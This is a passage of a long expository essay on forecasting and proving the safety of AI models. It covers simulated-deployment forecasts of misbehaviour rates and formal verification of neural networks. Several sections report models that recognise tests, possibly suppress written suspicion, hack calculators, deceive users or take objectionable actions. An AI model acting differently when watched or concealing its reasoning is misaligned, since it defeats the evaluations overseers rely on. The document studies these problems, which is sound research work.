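The simulation was closer than the simple forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the simple forecast, which predicts no change and so is certain to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group. Nobody knows before a release which categories belong in that group. Still, the simulation can warn a developer of a change, which a forecast of no change can never do, although the simulation also produces some false alarms and some false reassurance.

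The simulation's advantage over the Challenging Prompts in predicting actual rates is also uncertain. Williams and colleagues converted prompt scores into rates by fitting a line for each category through the results of just three earlier models. The simulation was more accurate than these estimates in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047. They do not treat this as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the estimates after seeing the outcomes.

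### Why the forecasts missed

A forecast can miss because the simulated setting differs from the live service, or because people's conversations with the new model differ from their conversations with the old one. To separate these causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own time in service. Call the forecast F, the rate in this second simulation S and the real rate R. Then

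R/F = (R/S) × (S/F).

R and S involve the same model and the same period of use, so R/S reflects the setting. S and F differ only in the conversations, so S/F reflects that difference. One ratio can be above 1 and the other below it, in which case they partly cancel. A forecast can therefore be good even when neither ratio is close to 1.

Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from differences between the test setting and the live service. With a perfect copy of the live service, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference in the software used to run the model, which they have since corrected. This is encouraging because engineers can control the software, unlike what people type.

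The repair has not removed the problem entirely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, compares simulated and real conversations with GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deceiving the user. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be explained by chance.

Tools make a faithful copy harder to build. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one session, and each result can depend on files or websites that have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to forecast. The researchers therefore had another language model imitate the tools for 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They showed a judge, also a language model, one real and one simulated ending to each session. At first,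 the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

Such improvements make it harder to build up a record of past forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. By the time GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts. It now compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that biases common to both tend to cancel. For coding work inside the company, this comparison suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its series, would take more actions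 that a user would strongly object to than the old model. OpenAI reports that it found increases of similar size when it monitored the model's real internal use.

### Misbehaviour that nobody has listed

Another registered hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about three of every 100,000 replies. The researchers searched a sample of about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind, which was consistent with the hypothesis.

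The researchers calculated the threshold by assuming that their search would find any behaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample. A behaviour with a true rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would occur 20 times on average and would have a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. With up to ten such behaviours, the chance that any of them occurred fewer than ten times would be at most 5%.

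The weak point is the assumption that the search never overlooks a behaviour that occurs ten times. The main evidence for this assumption is a single retrospective case, in which the automated search of a simulated GPT-5.1 found calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because calculator hacking was relatively common. GPT-5.4 could not provide further evidence because there was apparently nothing new to find.

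### Hiding the test from the model

OpenAI reports that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of tests for misaligned behaviour. Awareness can also grow during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on joint work with OpenAI, compares an early and a late version of a model from one training run and shows that the rate of awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

Replayed conversations give a chatbot few clues that it is being tested. The copy of GPT-5.2 that recognised nearly all the conventional tests was also shown replayed and real conversations, and it labelled 5.1% of the replayed ones and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. Some of the real conversations came from people who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

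The researchers also checked the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before it answered for signs that it thought it was being tested. The model mentioned a test of its alignment in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, compared with 26.8% of transcripts from tests for scheming, which means secretly working against its developers. A reply to the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that the simulated rate was lower than the real one because tool errors and other surprises, which make a model suspect a test, may be more common in real use.

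Simulations are less convincing for coding agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal company tasks. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models had produced the original sessions, so part of the gap between Astra's rate and the original rate may come from differences between models rather than flaws in the simulation.

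The forecast for Astra was favourable, with 34 flags for seriously objectionable actions compared with 73 for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. But this excludes only the tasks in which a model wrote down its suspicion, and Astra is much better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, so it may have suspected other tests without mentioning them.

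This problem is worse in conventional tests. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found that the model voiced awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its short evaluation were not substantial evidence either way.

### Testing with public conversations

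ChatGPT's conversations are private, so outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's study. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private ones. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

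Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat rates and real ones. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is loose, since a forecast of 10 per 100,000 could mean a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110. Yet GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat messages at a rate similar to the real one, even though people had written those messages more than a year before the model existed.

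The forecasts were much worse for misbehaviour that arises mainly in agentic tasks. In the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate most closely with such tasks, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. WildChat conversations are a poor match for these tasks. About two-thirds of those in the sample contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

Outside testers usually cannot see a model's written reasoning either. OpenAI's graders read that reasoning to look for misaligned behaviour. For example, they count a statement as a fabricated fact if the model presents it as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is not. Written reasoning offers evidence about how the model reached its answer, though it is not the network's internal computation. When the researchers hid it from the graders, the average error of the WildChat forecasts for misaligned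 behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that chance could explain. Sheahan and Carroll found a larger increase for one category, concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. Testing can do without a theory of the mechanism, but some of these tests depend on models continuing to reason in a form that graders can follow.

### What the next users will ask

The forecasts assume that people will use the next model much as they used the last one. New tools, world events and the time of year can quickly change what people ask. In the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's adjustments to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

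Recent conversations cannot help predict failures in uses that do not exist yet. People tend to give a more capable model longer and harder tasks, which the old conversations do not include, just as the sign reader's test did not include snow. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks revealed new kinds of failure that pre-release evaluations had missed, and the company paused access to the model. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, considers some such surprises inevitable until a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

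The simulation also stops after one reply. In real use, a new model's reply affects what the person types next, so the simulation may miss failures that build up over a long exchange. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates, but those estimates concerned the kinds of misbehaviour they were already tracking.

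Even if the next users behave exactly like the last, the method estimates the rates of common failures more precisely than those of rare ones. If researchers replay 200,000 conversations, a failure with a rate of 100 in 100,000 will occur about 200 times, with a standard deviation of 14, or 7% of the count. For a failure with a rate of 1 in 100,000, the expected count is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.4, or 70%. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and it still relies on adversarial tests to look for rare but severe failures.

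## The case for proving that failures cannot occur

OpenAI cannot rule out a failure in a conversation it has not tried, however many old conversations it replays. Supporters of formal verification want to rule out such failures with the formal methods that Boiten worked on, by proving that a system meets its specification for every input in a stated set. If the proof is correct, no input in that set, even one nobody has thought of, will make the system violate its specification.

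A proof can show that a failure cannot occur, which no test can do, but it covers only the stated inputs and the stated failure. Its value therefore depends on how large the set of inputs can be and on whether anyone can state the failures that matter.

### What a proof covers

Researchers most often prove local robustness, which means that no small change to a particular input alters the class the network assigns to it. Suppose the sign reader classifies a photograph as a stop sign. For a chosen limit ε, the network is robust at this photograph if "stop sign" keeps the highest score whenever each brightness value changes by at most ε.

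Testing cannot rule out every failure, because there are too many possible inputs to try. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three brightness values for each pixel, or 150,528 in all. If each value can rise by one level, fall by one or stay the same, there are 3^150,528 versions of the photograph, a number with more than 71,000 digits. A proof that none of these changes causes a failure has to cover all the versions at once.

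Local robustness means only that the photograph's close neighbours get the same answer, "stop sign", and that answer could still be wrong. Fog changes many pixels by far more than one level, so a foggy picture of the same sign falls outside the set.

### Bounding a network's output

Most verifiers calculate limits that a network's output cannot cross. A network with two units is enough to show how this works and why it is hard. Let x lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and let

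y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each unit on its own gives a value between 0 and 1, so y must lie between 0 and 2. This is true but loose. One unit reaches 1 only when x = 1, and the other only when x = −1, so they can't both do it. A verifier can recover the true range by splitting the problem on the sign of x. If x is positive, the second unit gives 0 and y = x. If x is negative, the first unit gives 0 and y = −x. Either way, y lies between 0 and 1.

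Loose bounds get worse from layer to layer. Suppose the next layer takes 2y − 1 as its x and repeats the calculation. The true range of its output is again 0 to 1. But a verifier that starts from the loose range of 0 to 2 finds that 2y − 1 lies between −1 and 3, so the two units can reach 3 and 1, and the new output seems to lie between 0 and 4. Every further layer doubles the upper bound. After ten layers it is 1,024, although the output never exceeds 1. (Part of this growth comes from the multiplication by 2, which also makes the output more sensitive to x as layers are added.)

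Splitting on the sign at every layer would recover the true range, but ten layers have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of signs. In general, n units with undecided signs can require up to 2ⁿ cases.

Modern verifiers reduce the need to split by bounding each unit with straight lines, a method called linear bound propagation. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1, which is the true upper bound on y. The verifier finds this bound without splitting because both lines are written in terms of x. The bounds are rarely this exact. At x = 0, each line allows a value of 0.5 where the unit gives 0, and such gaps can accumulate over thousands of units. Verifiers therefore still split, but only where the bounds are too loose to give an answer.

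### Advice to aircraft

Before 2017, specialised verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of networks with 300 units in six hidden layers. The networks came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which 45 small networks could replace using less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes in five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Earlier work on certification had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations could show that the networks never give dangerous advice.

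The paper's program, Reluplex, looks for an input that violates the property. It starts by assigning a value to every unit, even if some break the ReLU rule, then repairs one violation at a time. It splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. If it repairs every violation, it has found a counterexample, and if every case ends in a contradiction, the property holds. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the signs of all the others.

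For 41 of the 45 networks, Katz and colleagues proved that the score for "clear of conflict" always meets a set threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The program ran out of time on the other four. The proofs took about 110 hours in total and about 1.5 million splits, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ cases a single network could require in principle. For 42 networks, they also proved that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. The program used rounded arithmetic, so the researchers could not completely rule out rounding errors in these results.

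### Why some networks resist proof

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A fast method that worked in every case would therefore also give fast methods for many other hard problems, including 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of clauses like "a or b or not c" can all be made true at once by setting each variable to true or false.

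A network can encode such a puzzle. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or not c" fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 then and 0 for every other combination of true and false. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is positive for inputs between 0 and 1, which stand for neither true nor false, and 0 when x is 0 or 1. A network can add up these quantities for all the clauses and variables. Its output can reach 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so proving that the output is always positive amounts to proving that the puzzle has none.

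This result concerns the worst case, and the aircraft networks were far from it. A method that is fast on every network exists only if P = NP, which is still an open question, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

Until recently, the exponential time hypothesis gave a stronger reason for pessimism. It states that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is a positive constant. Because networks can encode 3-SAT, the hypothesis implied that verification time can grow exponentially with the number of units. In October 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the hypothesis is false. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the many lower bounds derived from the hypothesis could still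 be true, but it no longer supports them.

The refutation has not made verification any faster. Its algorithm applies to 3-SAT and similar puzzles with longer clauses, but not to NP problems in general. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

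### What verifiers can handle now

An annual competition is a good measure of progress since Reluplex. The organisers run every team's verifier on the same problems under a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting, won against 12 other tools. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The counterexamples are useful too, because each is an exact input on which the network fails.

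Three tools settled all 186 problems about the aircraft networks, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. These included the cases on which Reluplex had run out of time. The results of α,β-CROWN on six groups of problems show how uneven the progress has been:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
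| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Road-sign readers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The difficulty of verification depends on more than the number of parameters. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers are tiny, yet the tool failed on more than a third of their problems. Transformers, the kind of network behind modern chatbots, are harder to bound because they contain more kinds of nonlinear calculation than simpler networks. The team that set these problems had already made the transformers shallow and narrow to make them easier to verify.

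No tool proved any property of the networks that read road signs. The most accurate of these networks reads 96% of German test signs correctly, so a network can be accurate on average and still fail on images very close to ordinary photographs.

The overall success rate of 94% would be a poor estimate for networks in general, because participants propose the problems and vote on them, and the winning team supplied several of the sets. Some sets leave out the easiest cases, which makes the competition harder, but others use networks trained in ways that make proofs easier. Such training also reduces accuracy. One of these networks, for small colour images, classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% were both correctly classified and robust to changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures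 were 57.2% and 35.5%. The verifier reached no answer on 14.3% of images for a wider version of the first network, compared with 6.6% for the original, but widening the second network made almost no difference.

Researchers have begun to apply verification to language models, though with weaker guarantees. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a bounding method to GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to certify that tiny changes in the numbers representing a text will not alter the predicted next word. At one setting, the method certified 54% of 50 samples. Some certificates in these experiments were false, so the researchers increased a safety factor from 1.5 to 2. They then found no false certificates, but the share certified fell to 40%. The guarantee is partly empirical because the researchers chose the safety factor based on test results. GPT-2 is also small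 compared with Kimi K3, which has more than 20,000 times as many parameters.

Verifiers are also software and can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect, including one from α,β-CROWN. A late bug accounted for many of the 955 incorrect answers from a tool called Agate. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a reported counterexample only if it violates the property, so they can expose a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner, but this result is hard to interpret because the team that set the problems had already removed the images with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require verifiers to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

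### Guarantees from random noise

Another method, randomized smoothing, gives up certainty to handle much larger networks. It makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. A small change to the photograph only slightly changes how likely each noisy copy is, and the network gives the same answer whenever it sees the same copy, so the vote can't change much.

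This reasoning leads to an exact limit. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p be the probability that the network calls a noisy copy a stop sign. Let d be the size of a change to the photograph, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its values. After the change, the probability is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. "Stop sign" therefore keeps its majority for every change smaller than

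R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved this guarantee in 2019.

Nobody can run the network on every possible noisy copy, so researchers estimate p from a sample. Suppose brightness ranges from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and the network classifies all 1,000 sampled copies as a stop sign. Then p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives R = 0.62. The remaining 0.1% is the risk that an unlucky sample produced a false guarantee, not the chance that the network will misread an ordinary photograph.

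A distance of 0.62 allows one brightness value to change by 62% of its range, or all 150,528 values to change by only about 0.4 of a brightness level each. R increases slowly with more sampling, and would rise to 0.95 if the network agreed on 100,000 copies.

The method needs only the network's answers, so it can work on a network of any size or design. But the guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies of the photograph, not to the original network, which may behave differently. Noise can also make the answers less accurate, and running a network thousands of times for each photograph is slow for a moving car.

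### Shorter proofs through understanding

Verifiers can use a network's parameters without an explanation of how it works, but such an explanation may make a proof much shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested this idea on small one-layer transformers that output the largest of K numbers.

If there are 64 possible numbers and K = 4, the model has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running it on all of them proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but every extra number in the list multiplies the work by 64. A shorter proof can use the model's mechanism, which is roughly to give larger numbers more weight and copy the number with the most weight to the output. The proof can check how strongly the model favours the larger number in each of the 2,016 possible pairs, then use the weakest results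 to cover many inputs. It counts any input that these bounds cannot settle as a failure, so it gives a minimum accuracy that may be lower than the true one.

Gross and colleagues tried proofs based on different amounts of understanding of how the model works, and found preliminary evidence that more understanding allows shorter proofs. More faithful explanations also gave tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method can therefore test explanations, because a wrong account of the mechanism will tend to give a weak guarantee.

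The main obstacle is the part of a model's behaviour that an explanation leaves out. Suppose a mechanism accounts for nearly everything a model does, but leaves 1,000 small terms with no apparent pattern, each adding or subtracting 0.01. If their signs are random, they will typically add up to about 0.3 in either direction. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all have the same sign and add up to 10. Gross and colleagues call these terms structureless errors and found that they compound. The researchers suggest that larger models may need estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case proofs. Their models had only one layer and lacked several standard parts of a modern transformer, so this work shows a possible use for understanding how a model works, but not a practical way to verify a chatbot.

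### Who writes the specification

A proof can be correct while its specification is wrong. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" could never get the worst score when the other aircraft was distant and much slower, but Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable, which means the specification was too strict. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so if that advice was to turn, they may keep advising a turn when the other aircraft is far away.

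The gap between what researchers can prove and what they want to know is wider for language specifications. The sentence classifiers in the competition sort questions of two kinds, those asking whether the user is talking to a robot and those asking for medical advice. The team that set these problems used a separate language model to turn each sentence and many rewordings of it into 30 numbers each, then drew the smallest box containing the results. The specification requires the classifier to give the same answer everywhere in the box. But many points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be harmless. A rewording the team didn't include may also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

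Other specifications are easy to write once somebody suspects a problem. For the pneumonia network, one could require that marking a patient as asthmatic never lowers the predicted risk, whatever else the record contains. A proof would cover every possible record, whereas a test can only try many of them. This requirement compares two runs of the same network, which the competition's old specification language could not express but a version released in 2026 can. However, a proof about asthma would not have revealed the similar problem with chest pain.

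Even a known failure of chatbots can be hard to specify. An exact rule against inventing facts, for example, would need a definition of truth for every subject that people ask about. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour through software, data and rules faces fundamental limits, partly because even simplified forms of checking a system's meaning are NP-complete. NP-completeness is a weaker objection than it sounds, since verifying the aircraft networks also belongs to an NP-complete class of problems and now takes seconds. But even if checking is fast, the specification is still hard to write.

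### Proofs about the world

Some researchers want guarantees about the effects of an AI system's actions, which requires describing the world as well as the system. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose combining a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. They would require developers to show that such guarantees hold for systems above some level of risk or capability, just as operators of critical infrastructure must already meet high safety standards.

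In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can build the world model. He argues that the symbolic rules we have for physics, chemistry and biology are far from complete, and that even with complete rules it would be very hard to measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees.

A set of drone problems in the 2026 competition gives some support to both sides. The task was to show that a neural network would keep the drone stable, and α,β-CROWN proved this for 68 of 80 regions and found counterexamples in the other 12. These are proofs about a system that acts in the world, the kind Dalrymple and colleagues want. But the team that set the problems approximated the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network. The proofs therefore apply to a real drone only as far as that approximation is accurate, and covering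 wind or a damaged rotor would take a further argument.

In the LessWrong discussion of Dickson's essay, one defender of the approach replied that engineers don't need to verify every possible system, because they can design systems with verification in mind. Another commenter, who strongly favours software that comes with its own proofs, still thought the proposals that Dickson criticises were "wildly unrealistic".

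*Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives an example of designing for verification. An automated method worked out how a network had learned to add numbers, wrote the same algorithm as a Python program, and proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. People can then run the program instead of the network. The speaker calls this a toy example, and addition is a particularly favourable case because it has an exact specification and needs no world model. An opposing FAR.AI talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, discusses a proposal that would need a formal model of biology, and compares this to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Its speaker supports using AI to write verified software, but doubts that such software could compete with generally capable AI.

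Proofs have become much easier to find since these arguments began. The defender who replied to Dickson was counting on AI that could prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD by 2026. In 2022 Fortnow thought that a system able to fill in the details of his informal proofs was a long way off, but he now writes that AI models find the proofs themselves. AI can also write the verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used the coding agent Claude Code to build Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition with no incorrect answers. These advances make a statement easier to prove once somebody has written it down. But a proof that a car will always stop in time would still have to assume how its brakes behave on ice, and somebody would have to measure that.

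## The case that size and depth make failures harder to foresee

Large networks are generally harder to verify than small ones, but a network that is hard to verify may still fail in predictable ways. Four other ideas could support the claim that growth itself makes failures harder to foresee. Small differences between inputs may grow from layer to layer. A deep network can divide its inputs into an enormous number of pieces, each with its own rule. Researchers have more to inspect in a network with more parameters, and a more capable network ends up in more kinds of situations. One theoretical argument against the claim is that a network needs many parameters to behave smoothly.

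### Small differences across many layers

Suppose the sign reader receives two almost identical photographs, and each layer multiplies the difference between them by the same factor, called its gain. With a gain of 1.1, 100 layers would multiply the difference by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, and the network's answer to one photograph would be a poor guide to its answer to the other. (Kimi K3 has 93 layers, so 100 is realistic.) With a gain of 0.9, the difference would shrink to about 0.00003 of its original size. The last layer would then receive almost the same input for every sign, so the network would be predictable but useless for reading signs.

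Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked out the gain for networks with random weights, which is how networks start before training. Let N be the number of units in a layer, and draw each weight at random with mean zero and variance σ²/N. If the layers are wide, each one multiplies the squared difference between two nearly identical inputs by about

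χ = σ² × (the average squared slope of the units' rule).

The gain is √χ, so a gain of 1.1 means χ = 1.21. Nearby inputs converge when χ is below 1 (the ordered regime) and separate when it is above 1 (the chaotic regime). N cancels out of the formula, so adding width does not push a network towards chaos. The growth also has a limit. In the networks that Poole and colleagues simulated, the similarity between two inputs typically settled after about 20 layers at a level that did not depend on their initial similarity.

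A ReLU unit's slope is 1 when its input is positive and 0 otherwise, so the average squared slope is ½ and χ = σ²/2. A standard way to start training sets σ² = 2, which makes χ exactly 1. In *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021) proved that when such a network is given a curve of inputs, such as a photograph that slowly brightens, the length of the resulting curve of outputs does not grow with depth on average, and even shrinks slightly. Many researchers had believed that it grows exponentially.

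Engineers have a strong reason to start near χ = 1. During training, corrections pass backwards through the layers, and the same χ governs their size. At a gain of 1.1, the corrections that reach the first layers of a 100-layer network would be about 13,800 times larger than those at the end. At 0.9 they would almost vanish. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) calculates how many layers a signal can cross before it fades. In the ordered regime this is roughly −1/ln χ, which is 9 or 10 layers for χ = 0.9 and about 100 for χ = 0.99. In the paper's experiments on small images, networks could learn only if their depth was not much greater than this scale. The 100-layer network with a gain of 1.1 would probably never have learned anything, so it is a poor model of the deep networks people use.

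This reply is incomplete because training changes the weights and could move a network away from its starting point. Two common design features also limit how far differences can grow. One is the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output so that the layer only has to compute a change. *Mean Field Residual Networks* (Yang and Schoenholz, 2017) showed that residual connections often replace exponential growth with polynomial growth. If a difference grows exponentially by a factor of 13,800 over 100 layers, it grows by a factor of 190 million over 200, whereas a factor proportional to depth only doubles. The result covers random networks without normalisation, and in one ReLU design, growth in the backward direction remained exponential.

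Normalisation rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard size. If one block triples all of them, any difference between two inputs also triples, and the next normalisation step divides both by three. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes each normalisation step as projecting a word's list of numbers onto the surface of an ellipsoid, which helps explain why the numbers do not explode in deep networks.

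In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) followed a small disturbance through a trained language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The blocks that combine information between words and transform it within each word tended to stretch the disturbance, but normalisation counteracted them. Overall, the disturbance grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers, rather than multiplying steadily from layer to layer.

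They found something closer to chaos in the text the model wrote. They turned off all randomness in the choice of words and slightly altered the numbers representing a prompt. The model usually wrote the same words as before for a while, then chose a different one, after which the two texts quickly diverged. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so small differences have many more steps in which to affect a long answer. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can predict the exact wording of a long answer, but it concerns the length of the answer more than the depth of the network.

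A gain slightly above 1 is also plausible. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) measured the Lyapunov exponent, the natural logarithm of the average gain per step, in networks that apply the same kind of layer repeatedly. The successful networks had a maximum exponent of about 0.1, or a gain of about 1.1 per step. Useful networks may need some sensitivity to small differences, since two road signs that differ in a few pixels can mean different speed limits.

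People sometimes overstate the multiplication argument by multiplying together the largest gain that each layer could produce. This product is only an upper limit on the network's gain. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a maximum gain of 2, so for 50 such pairs the product is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The true gain is exactly 1, because each pair of layers returns the numbers unchanged. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) pairs this upper limit with a lower limit, the largest gain at inputs that researchers have tried, and the true maximum can lie anywhere between the two.

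### How many pieces a network has

The small network used earlier to explain verification also shows how depth can multiply the number of straight pieces in a network's graph. It computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), whose graph is a V with two straight pieces, and passes 2y − 1 to an identical layer. Each layer folds the line of inputs in half again, which doubles the number of pieces. Ten layers with 20 units in total therefore produce 1,024 pieces, while a single layer of 20 units can produce at most 21.

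In *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) proved the general result that, for a fixed number of inputs, the maximum number of pieces grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. They compare a layer to a fold in a sheet of paper, and later layers to a drawing on the folded sheet that appears on every part of it once it is unfolded.

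Within each piece, the output follows a single straight-line rule, so a few tests are enough to predict the network's behaviour throughout that piece. Those tests may reveal nothing about the neighbouring pieces. If the number of pieces grows very rapidly with depth, testers can check only a vanishingly small share of them.

But the theorem is about the maximum, and reaching it takes carefully arranged weights. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) took a network built to produce a sawtooth with many teeth, added a little random noise to its parameters, and found that most of the structure disappeared. They also proved that in a network with random weights, the average number of pieces along a line through the inputs is proportional to the number of units, regardless of the number of layers. A unit creates a new boundary only where its input crosses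 a threshold, and in a typical network that input rises and falls too few times to cross it often.

In their experiments, the number of pieces along a line started very close to the number of units. The number dipped and recovered as the networks learned to read handwritten digits, but it never rose exponentially. At that ratio, a network with 1,000 units would have about 1,000 pieces along a line, while the theoretical limit is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Montúfar and colleagues had pointed out that sufficiently tiny changes to the weights leave every piece intact, so random weights have some chance of producing a very complicated network, though that chance may be very small.

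A line contains only a small fraction of the possible photographs, and the number of regions across all inputs is far larger. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, bounded the average number of regions by a quantity that depends on the numbers of units and inputs but not on depth. For images of 784 pixels, a single layer of 192 random units already creates 2¹⁹² regions, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, which is far too many to test. Even a shallow network can therefore have too many regions to test, so the count is no reason to single out deep ones.

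More units make the pieces smaller. In the networks Hanin and Rolnick trained to read digits, the distance from an input to the nearest boundary was roughly one divided by the number of units, so doubling the units roughly halves the distance. Whether that makes a network less predictable depends on how much the rule changes at each boundary. A regular polygon with 1,000 sides has far more corners than a hexagon, but its direction changes much less at each one, so it is closer to a circle and anyone who knows one part can guess the rest.

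### More numbers to understand

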